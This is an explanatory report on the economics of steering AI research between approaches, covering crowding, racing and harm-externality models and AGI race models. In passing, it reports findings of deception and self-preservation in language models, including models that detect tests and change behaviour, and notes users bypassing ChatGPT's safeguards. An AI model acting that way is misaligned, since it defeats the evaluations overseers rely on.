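# Directing AI research between competing approaches: market incentives, regulation and the evidence on both

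## The choice between approaches to building AI

Researchers can build artificial intelligence (AI) in more than one way. Each approach, which economists often call a paradigm, has its own methods, software tools and trained people. Most of the field's money, computing power and talent now go to one approach, the large language model, which is the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Other approaches, some of them designed mainly for safety, have advanced less.

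The choice between approaches to building AI raises two questions. The first is whether private developers concentrate on the most advanced approach more than is good for society. The second is whether governments could do better, using subsidies, restrictions, taxes or rules about who pays for harm. Even if markets get the choice badly wrong, governments could make it worse, because regulators may know less about a young technology than the firms that build it.

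### Four approaches and what makes them rivals

Two AI systems can look very different and still be variants of one approach. Chatbots tuned for lawyers and for programmers, for example, share training code, hardware and staff, so most progress on one carries over to the other. Two approaches are rivals when they could do some of the same work, compete for the same limited people, computing power and money, and gain little from each other's progress.

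**Large language models extended by reinforcement learning.** A language model learns by predicting the next word in an enormous body of text. Developers then train it further with reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs for their results, such as a human rater's approval. The leading companies increasingly use their systems as agents that plan and act on their own across many kinds of task. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) treats this trend as the main source of danger.

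**World models.** A world model learns to predict what will happen next in an environment, often given a particular action, so that a robot or car can compare plans before it moves. Yann LeCun, who founded AMI Labs to build such systems, says next-word prediction works well for code and mathematics, but most of the physical world is far less predictable than language, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). His preferred design predicts an abstract summary of the future instead of every pixel, which takes much less computation. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports that one model of this type takes about 16 seconds to plan each action, compared with about four minutes for planning by generating images.

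**Non-agentic predictors** answer questions and pursue no goals. The research organisation LawZero calls its version Scientist AI. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives an example in which the system receives a statement about rain in Montreal on a given day in 2030 and replies with a probability of 0.05. The system's training data separate established facts from things people merely said, and no training signal depends on what happens after the system answers.

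**Systems with formal safety guarantees.** *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines these systems by three parts: a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings, a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof or a bound on the probability of harm. The paper contrasts this approach with testing, which can miss problems. It notes that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got round its safeguards within a day of its release.

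Some competing approaches are less compatible than others. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) rule out any reinforcement learning that would give their predictor a preference among future states of the world. Developers of language-model agents rely on rewards for results, so a laboratory could not train one model both ways. But Yoshua Bengio, LawZero's scientific director, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the method only requires changing the training objective and how the data are processed. If he is right, developers could reuse hardware and much of their know-how from language models. The data processing may still be a large job, because Bengio and colleagues list what sorting facts from claims must achieve but do not yet provide a finished algorithm for it.

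Many systems also combine approaches. The planner in *Grounded World Model* (2026) forecasts the future inside the internal representation of a ready-made model trained on images and language. With perfect forecasts, that representation would have allowed it to complete 93% of 288 test tasks, but without forecasting it completed 9%, so the system needs both the representation and the forecasting. *Textual Planning with Explicit Latent Transitions* (2026) likewise presents its system as a combination of language-model planning and learned world models. Bengio and colleagues allow for their predictor to be used inside an agent to veto dangerous actions. The line between agent and non-agent is also gradual. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) divide agency into what a system can do, how far it pursues goals and how intelligent it is, all of which vary by degree.

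Hybrid systems combine approaches, so anyone counting how much research each approach receives must decide how to classify them. Hybrids also complicate the case for funding diverse approaches, because if better language models make better world models, some of the money spent on the leading approach also helps its rivals.

### Rate, direction and safety work

Economists distinguish the rate of innovation, or how much research people do in total, from its direction, or which technologies they research. In *Distorted Innovation* (2023), the economist Daron Acemoglu illustrates the difference with antibiotics and dietary supplements, which both came out of research and reached billions of people. In the 2010s Americans spent about $10 billion a year on antibiotics and more than $30 billion on supplements, though he notes that no well-established studies show a benefit from supplements. A tax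 credit for all research would raise the rate of innovation in both fields and leave the balance between them to the market.

Safety research can likewise either improve the leading approach or try to replace it. Developers can make a language model safer with further training, output filters and more tests, without moving to another approach. Scientist AI is an attempt to replace the design. The label "safety research" covers both kinds of work. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), for example, has a heading for systems guaranteed safe by design, which includes formally verified programs and world models. A government that doubles its safety budget may thus change the direction of AI research a lot or hardly at all, depending on which projects it pays for.

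Whether switching approaches is worthwhile depends partly on how far safety work within the leading approach can go. In *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*, Bryan and Teodoridis (2024) wrote that more complex models may be easier to interpret and to align with users' intentions, and that firms competing to sell coding assistants may produce more controllable systems as a by-product. Two years later, Bengio and colleagues pointed to growing evidence of deception and self-preservation in language models, including models that detect a test and adjust their behaviour. These findings make it riskier to rely on commercial pressure alone, but they do not refute Bryan and Teodoridis's hope, since a model can become more useful and controllable in ordinary work while also getting better at recognising tests.

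### Who decides the direction

Nobody chooses the direction of AI research as a whole, but firms have the most influence because most other organisations can't afford to develop the biggest models. In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) argue that a company whose products, customers and expertise centre on one kind of AI will tend to keep developing it. Start-ups often develop the same kind, because they build on the large firms' platforms or hope to sell those firms their technology.

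Investors decide which firms can afford to continue. AP's *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) reports that they have committed trillions of dollars to the leading chatbot developers. Some also back rivals, and LeCun reportedly raised $1 billion for AMI Labs (Dina, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, 2026).

Individual researchers also choose between approaches. Louis Castricato had studied language models for more than seven years when he left Brown University to found a world-model company. He told AP that the period of fundamental research on language models was basically over. Reputation, as well as money, affects these choices. Acemoglu suggests that many computer scientists most admire algorithms that equal humans at a task, which would draw talent toward automation whatever its social value.

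Governments support universities partly so that someone will explore paths with no obvious commercial return. Bryan and Teodoridis doubt that academics are as free as this implies. They argue that academics choose projects with journals, grants and reputations in mind, and that growing specialisation narrows the range of ideas each of them would consider.

Public funders can shift effort quickly. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency had set aside £18 million for adapting machine-learning models within a programme on mathematical safety guarantees. The programme's director, Ammann, writes in *Safeguarded AI* that the agency moved the money to tools for mathematical modelling and proof because frontier AI had progressed faster than expected. The programme now plans to use fleets of AI agents to produce the formally verified work. Castricato also moved effort away from improving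 language models, but did so because the field seemed to be running short of discoveries.

Regulators mostly act on products and only indirectly on research. They can ban a use or a line of research before any harm occurs (an ex ante restriction), order a product off the market, or require its maker to pay for harm afterwards (ex post liability). A firm that expects any of these will consider it when deciding what to study.

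### Externality, social planner and option value

Economists use a few concepts to judge whether all these decisions add up to a good result. An externality is a harm or benefit to others that the person who causes it neither pays for nor is paid for. The standard example is a factory that pollutes a river and harms people downstream. A tax equal to the damage would make the factory owner take that harm into account. An externality can also be a benefit, as when an inventor's failed experiment saves ten other laboratories a year of work and the inventor receives nothing for it.

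A social planner is an imaginary decision-maker who weighs the benefits and harms to everyone. Suppose every driver into a city takes the motorway because it is slightly faster than the back road. Each driver ignores the delay that one more car imposes on the rest, so a planner would send some of them by the back road. Economists use the planner's outcome as a benchmark for the market's. The difference between them is the most that a perfectly informed policy could gain, and a real government should expect less.

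Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. A traveller who pays extra for a refundable ticket is buying it. Society might likewise pay some researchers to keep working on a lagging approach in case the leading one proves harmful. However, Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, finds that extra work on the leading approach can sometimes serve the same purpose.

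### The case for early steering and the case for patience

Acemoglu has called for steering AI research early since before chatbots became popular. In *Harms of AI*, Acemoglu (2021) conceded that there was no conclusive evidence that AI's costs were imminent or substantial, but wanted people to understand them before they became hard or impossible to reverse. He thought that more competition might not be enough and that governments might need policies to redirect AI research. Five years later, Acemoglu and colleagues blamed the direction of AI development on firms' incentives, existing business models and an ideology whose highest goal is machines that surpass all human abilities. At a panel on their proposals, reported by MIT Sloan, speakers warned that design choices become much harder to change once a system is in wide use. Acemoglu (2026) repeated the call for early steering in *Automation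 Led to Economic Misery. AI Doesn’t Have To*, an essay for The Atlantic.

Some of this bears only loosely on the choice between approaches. Acemoglu and colleagues want AI that makes workers' skills more valuable, which they describe as a different vision for using existing and emerging technologies rather than a fundamentally distinct technology. Their argument would hold even if language models had no rivals. *Distorted Innovation* is also cautious about steering research. In it, Acemoglu assumes that competing firms and scientists are best placed to experiment, and he concentrates on distortions that an outsider can measure, such as pollution or unequal profit margins. He admits that it is harder to tell whether an untried approach would do better, or whether researchers' enthusiasm for a popular one is a fad. Those questions are much of what a government would have to judge when choosing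 between language models and world models.

Bryan and Teodoridis agree that markets misdirect innovation, but they doubt that regulators can know enough, early enough, to correct it. The first draft of the European Union's AI Act, from 2021, runs to more than 100 pages and never mentions "large language model" or "generative", yet by 2024 generative AI had become the main regulatory concern. Rules written that early can miss the real danger. They can also prevent experiments that would have revealed or solved a harm. A cap on model size, for example, would do this if larger models turned out to be easier to control. Bryan and Teodoridis would reserve advance restrictions for specific, foreseeable and preventable harms, rely more on liability, and make any rule easy to revise.

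The European example gives some support to both sides. Legislators failed to foresee a technology three years ahead. But the technology also went quickly from unmentioned to dominant, which worries people who fear that society will discover harms only after it can no longer change course easily. Much of the disagreement is about whether good information will arrive before a technology becomes entrenched.

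More sceptical writers doubt that anyone has shown a need to steer AI research. In a blog reply to Acemoglu and colleagues, Gans found no clear account of what the market fails to price in AI, as it failed to price pollution from fossil fuels. AEI's *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026) adds that government planners lack the specialised, up-to-date knowledge needed to pick winning technologies. Acemoglu and colleagues do suggest possible market failures. For instance, managers may automate to weaken well-paid workers' bargaining position, even where this lowers total output. The disagreement is therefore partly an empirical one about how large such effects are in AI.

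Each kind of evidence can establish different things. An economic model shows what follows from its assumptions, but not whether they fit AI. Historical cases show that an industry can get stuck with an inferior technology, but they give little idea of how often this happens because historians tend to write about the striking ones. Counts of papers, researchers, computing power and investment measure how concentrated research is. Nobody can judge from them whether it is too concentrated, because what the social planner would have chosen can't be observed. Natural experiments come closest to showing cause and effect. When an event or rule affects only some firms, for reasons unrelated to the outcome, researchers can compare those firms with the rest. If the firms studied are carmakers or drug companies, someone still has to judge whether AI developers would respond the same way.

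## Economic models of why developers crowd into the leading approach

Economists have built several models in which competing researchers put too much effort into whichever line of work currently looks best. The researchers in these models are well informed and choose sensibly for themselves, but they take prizes from one another, rush to finish first, neglect work whose benefits come late or ignore harm to outsiders. Most of the models are about patents, cars or medicines, so applying them to language models and their rivals takes some care.

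### Crowding

Suppose a fixed number of researchers can work on either of two approaches. The prize for success is 2 for the leading approach and 1 for the lagging approach. If a share s of the researchers works on an approach, the chance that one of them succeeds is h(s). This chance rises with s, but each additional researcher raises it by less than the one before. Everyone working on an approach is equally likely to win its prize, so each researcher's expected payoff, called the average return, is the prize times h(s)/s.

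Researchers move to the approach with the higher average return until the two averages are equal. But each newcomer adds only the marginal return to the total, which is the prize times h′(s), the rate at which the chance of success rises with s. The rest of what the newcomer expects to win comes from researchers already there, whose own chances of winning fall. A social planner would therefore make the marginal returns equal.

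Take h(s) = 1 − exp(−3s) as an example. The market settles where

2 × (1 − exp(−3s)) / s = (1 − exp(−3(1 − s))) / (1 − s),

which puts about 80% of researchers on the leading approach. The planner's condition is 2 × 3exp(−3s) = 3exp(−3(1 − s)). Its solution is s = (3 + ln 2)/6, or about 62%.

The leading approach has a 91% chance of success under the market's split of researchers, compared with 84% under the planner's, but the lagging approach's chance falls from 68% to 45%. Total expected value falls by about 4%, from 2.37 to 2.27. One more researcher would then add three times as much value to the lagging approach as to the leading one, but nobody switches because the average return is the same in both.

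Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021), in *On the Direction of Innovation*, prove a general version of this result for a range of research problems. They assume that inventors earn the full social value of their inventions, which removes the usual reasons why markets might misdirect research. They also fix the total number of researchers, so too many people on one problem means too few on another. In the standard model of a patent race, where each researcher has the same constant chance of making the discovery at any moment, too many people work on the problems with the highest expected return. A problem can have a high return because it is valuable, easy or cheap to solve. The leading approach could therefore attract too many researchers even if its long-run prospects were no better than its rivals'.

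The result depends on how quickly returns diminish. Suppose h(s) is s raised to a fixed power a, between 0 and 1. The average return is then the prize times s^(a−1), and the marginal return is the average return multiplied by a. Since a is the same for both approaches, equal average returns imply equal marginal returns, so the market allocation matches the planner's. With some other functions, the market allocates too few people to the leading approach.

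| Chance of success h(s) | Market's share on the leading approach | Planner's share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 − exp(−3s) | 80% | 62% |
| √s | 80% | 80% |
| (s + √s)/2 | 90% | 94% |

The market makes the same choice in the top two rows, but that choice is a mistake only in the top row. Knowing that 80% of researchers work on the leading approach isn't enough to tell the two cases apart. That also requires the elasticity of success, the percentage by which the chance of success rises when the number of researchers rises by 1%. In the exponential example, it is about 0.24% for the leading approach at the market's split and 0.73% for the lagging one. In the square-root example, it is 0.5% for both. Hopenhayn and Squintani show that the market overcrowds the best problems when this elasticity falls as more people join. They add that it must fall eventually, because a probability can't exceed one.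 That is a good reason to expect overcrowding somewhere, but it doesn't establish that language-model research has reached the point where the elasticity falls.

The losses can be much larger when researchers move on to new problems after each discovery. Hopenhayn and Squintani give an example with two researchers, two rounds of work and two problems, worth 3 and 1. In each round, a researcher working alone on a problem solves it with probability 3/8, and two working on the same problem solve it with probability 1/2. The expected total over both rounds is about 2.55 if they split up at first and 2.50 if both start on the bigger problem. Splitting up does better because the bigger problem will still be there in the second round if nobody has solved it. But both researchers start on the bigger problem, because when one does, the other expects 1.25 from joining in and only 0.90 from taking the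 smaller one.

Moving between problems can also be expensive. When one team makes a discovery, everyone else working on that problem has to pay to start again elsewhere, as a language-model specialist would if a rival's breakthrough forced them to retrain. Researchers deciding whether to join a problem ignore this cost to the others. Hopenhayn and Squintani estimate that if researchers never move between problems, crowding reduces the value of research by at most about 20%, under one common assumption about how the values of inventions vary. If researchers can move, a rough calculation using estimates of patent values gives a far bigger loss. The market achieves only about 28% of the attainable value if each move costs 1 million, and about 17% as the cost of moving approaches zero.

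The loss grows as the cost of moving falls, because more people then move to the best problems, until the total cost of moving uses up the extra value of those problems. If moving costs nothing, however, the loss disappears and it is best to put everyone on the most valuable problem. A result that jumps from a loss of 83% to no loss shouldn't be used to estimate the loss in AI research. The 4% in the worked example isn't an estimate for AI either, since it comes from a function chosen for convenience.

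The underlying cause of crowding is that nobody owns an unsolved problem. An owner would hire another researcher only if the researcher added more than they cost, after subtracting the loss to those already at work. Patents don't fix this, because they give ownership of a solution only once someone has found it. In AI, several companies sell similar chatbots and keep much of their research secret, so they plausibly duplicate each other's work and take each other's customers. But their rivalry may also lower prices and improve the products. The model leaves out this benefit by assuming that an invention is worth as much to its inventor as to society.

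### Racing to finish first

In the crowding model, researchers choose good problems, but too many choose the same ones. Competition can also make them choose worse problems. Suppose a firm can spend one year on an invention worth 60 or two years on a better one worth 100, and whoever finishes first takes the whole market. A firm with no rivals would choose the better invention. With two firms, each does better by choosing the quick one, whatever the other does. If the other firm works on the better invention, choosing the quick one earns 60, while choosing the better one gives an even chance at 100, worth 50 on average. If the other firm works on the quick invention, choosing it too earns 30 on average, while choosing the better one earns nothing. Both firms therefore choose the quick invention, and society gets 60 instead of 100.

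In *The direction of innovation*, Bryan and Lemus (2017) build a general model in which firms race toward easy but less valuable projects. They also find a distortion that can push firms toward difficult work. Firms rarely capture all of an invention's social value, and they prefer projects where they capture more of it, even hard ones. Research guided by the market can therefore be too cautious or too ambitious. In AI, both distortions might favour the leading approach. Improving a language model can bring in revenue within months, and few rivals can afford to copy a very large training run. Tools for proving that a system is safe would take longer to develop, and other firms might use them without paying.

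Patents and prizes may fail to correct the direction of research even when they bring about the right total amount. In the two-firm example, doubling both rewards leaves each firm's choice unchanged. To change it, a government would have to pay extra for the better invention, which means knowing how valuable and difficult that invention was before anyone had made it. Bryan and Lemus conclude that an effective policy must take account of inventions that firms could have discovered but didn't. A version of their abstract posted on the economics blog Marginal Revolution (2017) before the article came out adds that patents and prizes may leave society worse off than no policy at all.

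Larger rewards can make the problem worse. Bryan, Lemus and Marshall (2020), in *Crises and the Direction of Innovation*, study the rush to develop Covid-19 vaccines and treatments. In their model, high payoffs attract more innovators, which increases total research, but the added competition also shifts effort toward quicker, less promising inventions. If AI works the same way, the large sums that investors have committed to it could speed up research while making its direction worse.

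This mechanism is weaker where finishing first matters less. If a better approach could arrive two years late and still win most customers, firms would have a reason to work on it. The model also isn't a general argument for variety in research. As Hopenhayn and Squintani point out, Bryan and Lemus assume that researchers can change projects at no cost and don't duplicate each other's work. Under those assumptions, the best plan is to put everyone on the most valuable project and then move them all to the next. The inefficiency in the model comes from firms choosing the wrong project, and to correct this, a government would have to know which project was right.

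### Work on approaches not yet in demand

Some research is useful only after customers or conditions change. Acemoglu (2012), in *Diversity and Technological Progress*, gives the example of cars. Until the 2000s, almost all vehicle research went into improving petrol engines, although people widely expected a large future market for cars that ran on other energy sources. An inventor could sell a better petrol engine at once but had to wait for demand to sell a better electric motor, and by then someone else would probably have improved on it.

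He shows the effect with one scientist who divides a fixed amount of time between a current technology and an alternative. The scientist can sell an improvement to the current technology immediately. The alternative may replace the current technology in the next period. Before then, someone else may improve on whatever the scientist has invented, and then the scientist earns nothing more from it. Society still benefits, because the later inventor builds on the earlier work.

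Suppose each improvement raises quality by 20%, the alternative has a 50% chance of taking over, and the chance of success is the square root of the time spent. If a later inventor overtakes the scientist half the time, the scientist spends 96% of the time on the current technology, compared with 89% for a planner. If this happens 90% of the time, the scientist spends 99.8% on the current technology and the planner 88%. A success with the current technology is then worth 21 times as much to the scientist as a success with the alternative, but only 2.7 times as much to the planner. Faster progress by others therefore makes the scientist almost abandon the alternative, while the planner gives it slightly more time. Crowding was harmless under the same square-root function, so the effect of being overtaken is separate from the effect of crowding.

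The case for variety is weaker in Acemoglu's larger model, which has many products and scientists. When all scientists seek profit, it is an equilibrium for all of them to work on current technologies. Moving a few to the alternatives raises long-run growth only if new technologies replace old ones at a rate above η/(ζγ). Here η is the rate at which scientists improve each current technology, γ is the quality of the neglected alternative relative to the current technology, and ζ is how much easier the alternative is to improve. Acemoglu assumes that ζγ is at most 1, so for the move to raise growth, new technologies must replace old ones more often than scientists improve the old ones.

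AI is unlikely to meet that condition, because a switch from language models to a fundamentally different approach should be much rarer than an improvement to language models. The smaller example favours variety more readily because it assumes that the first hours spent on a neglected technology are extremely productive, whereas in the larger model each scientist is equally productive however many others work on the same technology. As with crowding, the result depends heavily on how quickly returns diminish.

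Acemoglu suggests that variety among researchers is a partial remedy. Some are better at the work the alternative needs, some are more confident that it will take over, and some enjoy working on what others ignore. In his model, a little more of this variety can raise growth, but a very large increase might not, because it could send almost half of all scientists to technologies that nobody uses yet. LeCun's move to world models is an example of this variety. But researchers can follow their own beliefs only if someone pays for the work. Even a scientist who is very sceptical of language models may have little freedom to work on alternatives at a company that sells chatbots.

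The effect also depends on patent law. An inventor who makes a large enough advance owes nothing to the people whose work made it possible, and patents last only twenty years. Acemoglu notes that closing this gap would be impractical, since everyone who works on lasers would have to pay royalties to Einstein, Heisenberg and Bohr. He also cautions that even if more variety would have turned out better in several cases, such as electric cars, this doesn't show that it was the better choice beforehand.

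### Harm that developers don't pay for

The mechanisms described so far would operate even if AI harmed nobody. Acemoglu's *Distorted Innovation* adds one that depends on harm to others. It models two technologies that can do similar jobs, such as fossil fuels and renewable energy, and scientists who work on whichever is more profitable. If one technology causes damage that its owners don't pay for, it attracts too much research.

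The earlier example, with h(s) = √s, shows how large the effect might be. Without harm to others, the market and the planner both put 80% of researchers on the leading approach. If success with that approach still earns developers 2 but causes harm of 0.5 to other people, the market's share stays at 80% and the planner's falls to 69%. If the harm is 1, the planner divides researchers equally. These figures assume that the size of the harm is known. The harms of advanced AI are very uncertain, and the crowding model can't capture how that uncertainty changes the planner's problem.

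Profit margins can distort research too. Acemoglu finds that technologies with higher markups (a larger gap between price and production cost) attract too much research. A high markup also makes people use a technology less, which is a reason to want more of it, but in his model the effect on research is stronger. He suspects that this favours cures over prevention in medicine. One of his examples is the melanoma drug Yervoy, which cost $120,000 for four doses and extended life by about four months. An AI approach that mainly prevents accidents might similarly attract too little research if customers pay more for new abilities than for avoided harm.

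He combined data from earlier studies of automation, medical research and car engines with rough estimates of harms and markups. He concluded that the distortions could be substantial in all three fields and that correcting them could bring sizable benefits. He calls this evidence suggestive, and none of the three studies compares approaches to building AI. Applying his method to language models and world models would require an estimate of the harm each is likely to cause.

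Several recent models deal with AI directly, though their firms choose how fast to go, not which approach to use. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the chance that AGI leads to catastrophe. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes into speed and the risk of catastrophe rises. The same trade-off may apply to the choice of approach. If a safer approach is also slower, a developer that adopts it would fall behind its rivals, just as it would if it spent longer on testing.

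When there are enough firms, they race to build AGI even though achieving it has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win (quoted in UChicago Harris, 2026). Suppose two firms could build AGI. If either does, the winner gains 50, but each firm expects to lose 60 from a possible catastrophe. Neither would build it if the other stayed out, because it would lose 10 on average. But if one firm is building AGI anyway, the other expects to lose 60 if it stays out and only 35 if it joins, since joining gives it an even chance of winning the 50.

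In this example, joining is better by 25 whether the expected loss is 60 or 6,000. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk (2025)* uses a different method and similarly finds conditions under which the size of the catastrophic risk does not affect the decision to race. The argument holds only if one more competitor hardly changes the danger. If a firm's entry makes a catastrophe much more likely, or if its restraint persuades others to slow down, a larger danger gives it a reason to hold back.

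*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) allows for such restraint. In its model, two firms continuously choose how fast to advance their capabilities while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm's capabilities exceed that knowledge. When the firms are level, both pause if they are only a little ahead of safety knowledge, but both race if they are further ahead. Faster safety research doesn't prevent this race, even when safety knowledge advances almost as fast as the firms can.

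Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate two motives for racing, the commercial prize for arriving first and the externality that each firm bears only part of the danger it creates. In an example with three firms, racing takes them from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. If a common rule set every firm's research effort to maximise their joint payoff, the same progress would take 69 months and the probability would be about 4%. Removing the contest for the prize while leaving the externality closes more than 90% of the gap between these two probabilities. In a case where racing carries a 25% risk instead of 75%, removing the contest closes 69% of the gap.

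These percentages depend on which motive Gan removes first. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap in the high-risk case and 44% in the low-risk case. The 18 months and the 75% are also inputs, taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes AI forecasts. Gan then made the contest strong enough for firms to race that fast, so the exercise is not independent evidence that they would. It shows that if they did, carelessness about other people's risk would not be enough to explain it.

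The race models also differ on how much one careful firm can achieve. According to UChicago Harris, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a firm that credibly commits to more safety should lead its competitors to slow down too. In Gan's example, the rivals slow down only partially, so one firm's restraint achieves much less than a rule for everyone. By analogy, if one company moved to a safer approach on its own, few others might follow, particularly if its departure improved their chances of winning.

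### When concentration is efficient

In some of the same models, it can also be right to put almost everyone on one approach. In Hopenhayn and Squintani's work, this is the best plan when each additional researcher is as productive as the last and researchers can switch problems without loss. Shared tools and know-how can strengthen the case for concentration, because an improvement to them helps far more people in a large field than in a small one. For example, a programmer who improves the software for training language models makes thousands of other people more productive.

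In one version of Acemoglu's model in *Distorted Innovation*, scientists become more productive as more of them work in the same field. If doubling the number of scientists quadrupled their output, splitting them evenly between two equally good approaches would produce half as much in total as putting them all on one. Over time, he writes, this benefit of working in the same field becomes path dependence, in which past advances in a field make further advances there easier.

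Increasing returns justify choosing one approach, but not necessarily the leading one. Under the same assumption that output quadruples when the number of scientists doubles, scientists can get stuck on one approach even if the other is worth twice as much. If everyone works on the worse approach, a scientist who moves to the better one has no colleagues, tools or earlier results to build on, and produces almost nothing. No one therefore gains by moving alone, although all of them would gain by moving together. Acemoglu lists this kind of coordination failure among the possible distortions but doesn't try to measure it. Widespread adoption can make switching harder, because customers then have to move as well as scientists.

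Progress on the leading approach can also help its rivals. In the exponential example, the planner wanted 62% of researchers on the leading approach. If each hour spent on that approach also counts as half an hour of work on the lagging one, the planner wants about 97% on the leading approach. The market then puts too few researchers there, only about 67%, because developers of the lagging approach gain useful knowledge from work they didn't do, which makes their field more attractive.

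The figure of half an hour of benefit for every hour is arbitrary, and the true figure surely differs between approaches. The *Grounded World Model* planner gained a lot from earlier research on models of images and language. Work on formal safety guarantees can use language models to write proofs, but better chatbots don't by themselves provide a mathematical description of how a system affects the world. The argument also covers only the benefits of research. If the leading approach does serious harm before its rivals are ready, their faster progress may come too late.

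### Customers who pay for safer AI

Developers also have a commercial reason to reduce some harms, because unsafe products can cost their customers money. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that provides a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. To reduce this risk, each agency can train the model further on its own data or pay more for a model that the provider has already made safer.

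In his model, more safety training data makes accidents rarer, but each additional batch helps less. A business's cost per unit of output is a + b/n^β, where a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, n is the amount of effective safety data, b is how costly accidents are, and β is how quickly training reduces them. The businesses buy data until the next batch costs more than it saves. They buy more when accidents are costlier, the market is larger or data are cheaper.

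Tsoy finds that competing businesses generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profits. Each business benefits partly by lowering its own costs and taking sales from the others, so some of their spending cancels out. This is also a form of crowding, with the excess effort going into safety. But stronger competition can reduce safety spending, because it lowers profits and leaves businesses with less to gain from cutting their costs.

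The model provider has weaker incentives to invest in safety. Its safety work is especially valuable because it benefits every business that uses the model, but the provider has to negotiate its fee with each business separately and recovers only part of that value. It may therefore invest less than would be best for the industry. The businesses would be willing to pay for more safety if they could agree to do so together.

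Tsoy's result differs from that of the AGI race model, where more competition reduces safety, but the two models are about different harms. In Tsoy's model, accidents are frequent and fairly small, and they cost money for the businesses that decide how much to spend on preventing them. In the AGI race model, a single catastrophe harms everyone, and no firm can win customers afterwards by having been more careful. Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. His main measure of welfare also leaves out direct harm to consumers from accidents, and he assumes that AI isn't disruptive enough for one business to use it to drive the others out of the market.

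Even when customers pay for safety, they pay for a safer version of the product they already use. The businesses in Tsoy's model can buy more training for a language model, but they can't choose a different approach. Their spending could make the leading approach less harmful, which would weaken the case for replacing it. The spending would also give developers more revenue and safety data for language models, making it harder for a rival approach to catch up.

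## Economic models of what concentration costs when harms are uncertain

The crowding models assume the value of each approach is known. With AI, much of the worry is that the leading approach could turn out to be harmful after most researchers have committed to it. A second approach might then be very valuable, but it might also be harmful, and nobody can be sure until people have used it. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, Journal of Public Economics, 2025) is the main attempt to model this problem. The AI debate prompted the model, but it describes any technology with uses across the economy, and its numbers don't come from AI data.

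### Two approaches with unknown harms

Two approaches, A and B, start out equal, and neither has a usable product. A fixed pool of scientists divides between them in each of two periods. If a share s works on A, A's quality rises by one step, ∆, with probability h(s), and B's rises by the same amount with probability h(1 − s).

After each round of research, every sector of the economy chooses approach A or B. Gans places the sectors on a line from 0 to 1. A sector at position i gets (1 − i) times the quality of A, or i times the quality of B. If A and B are equally advanced, a sector at 0.1 gets nine times as much from A as from B, and a sector in the middle gets the same from either.

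Each approach may also harm outsiders. The harm is δ with initial probability µ and zero otherwise, independently for each approach. A sector that gets more out of an approach also does more harm with it, so a sector at position i that uses a harmful A causes harm of (1 − i)δ. By assumption, µ is at most one half and δ lies between ∆ and 2∆, so a harmful approach is worth using after two steps of progress but not after one.

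People discover harm by using the technology. If A is harmful and a fraction I of sectors use it in the first period, the harm comes to light with probability I. If no harm appears, Bayes' rule gives a lower probability that A is harmful:

µ(1 − I) / [µ(1 − I) + 1 − µ].

For example, if µ is 0.4 and half the sectors use A without any sign of harm, the probability falls to 0.25. If all of them do, it falls to zero. The probability for an approach that nobody uses stays at 0.4.

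### Why scientists follow the early leader

Suppose A advances in the first period and B doesn't. Every sector then uses A, and by the second period this version of A is free to all. A team that improves A again earns ∆/2 in total, or 5∆/12 if B advances in the same period. A team that advances B only brings it level with the free version of A, so it earns ∆/4, or ∆/6 if A advances again in the same period. Success with A therefore pays between 2 and 2.5 times as much as success with B.

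With h(s) = √s, the function for which crowding was harmless in the earlier examples, about 88% of scientists choose A, even though scientists and sectors can switch at no cost. They would make the same choice after learning that A was harmful, because nobody charges them for the harm.

### When the planner doubles down

Now suppose first-period use has revealed that A is harmful, while B remains undeveloped and uncertain. Take ∆ = 1 and δ = 1.5. If neither approach advances again, A isn't worth using and society gets nothing.

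If only A advances, its quality is 2 and its harm is 1.5. The average of (1 − i) across all sectors is one half, so using A in every sector is worth ½ × (2 − 1.5) = 0.25. If only B advances, its quality is 1 and its expected harm is 1.5µ, so using B in every sector is worth ½ × (1 − 1.5µ). If both advance, each sector can use whichever suits it better.

| What advances in the second period | Value if µ = 0.2 | Value if µ = 0.4 |
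| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Only A | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Only B | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Both | 0.45 | 0.34 |

Advancing only A and advancing only B are equally valuable when µ = (δ − ∆)/δ, which is one third here. The planner puts more than half of the scientists on B when µ is below one third, and more than half on A when µ is above it. Gans calls favouring A, the approach already known to be harmful, doubling down. A second step makes A good enough to outweigh its harm, whereas a single step on B produces a mediocre technology that may also be harmful.

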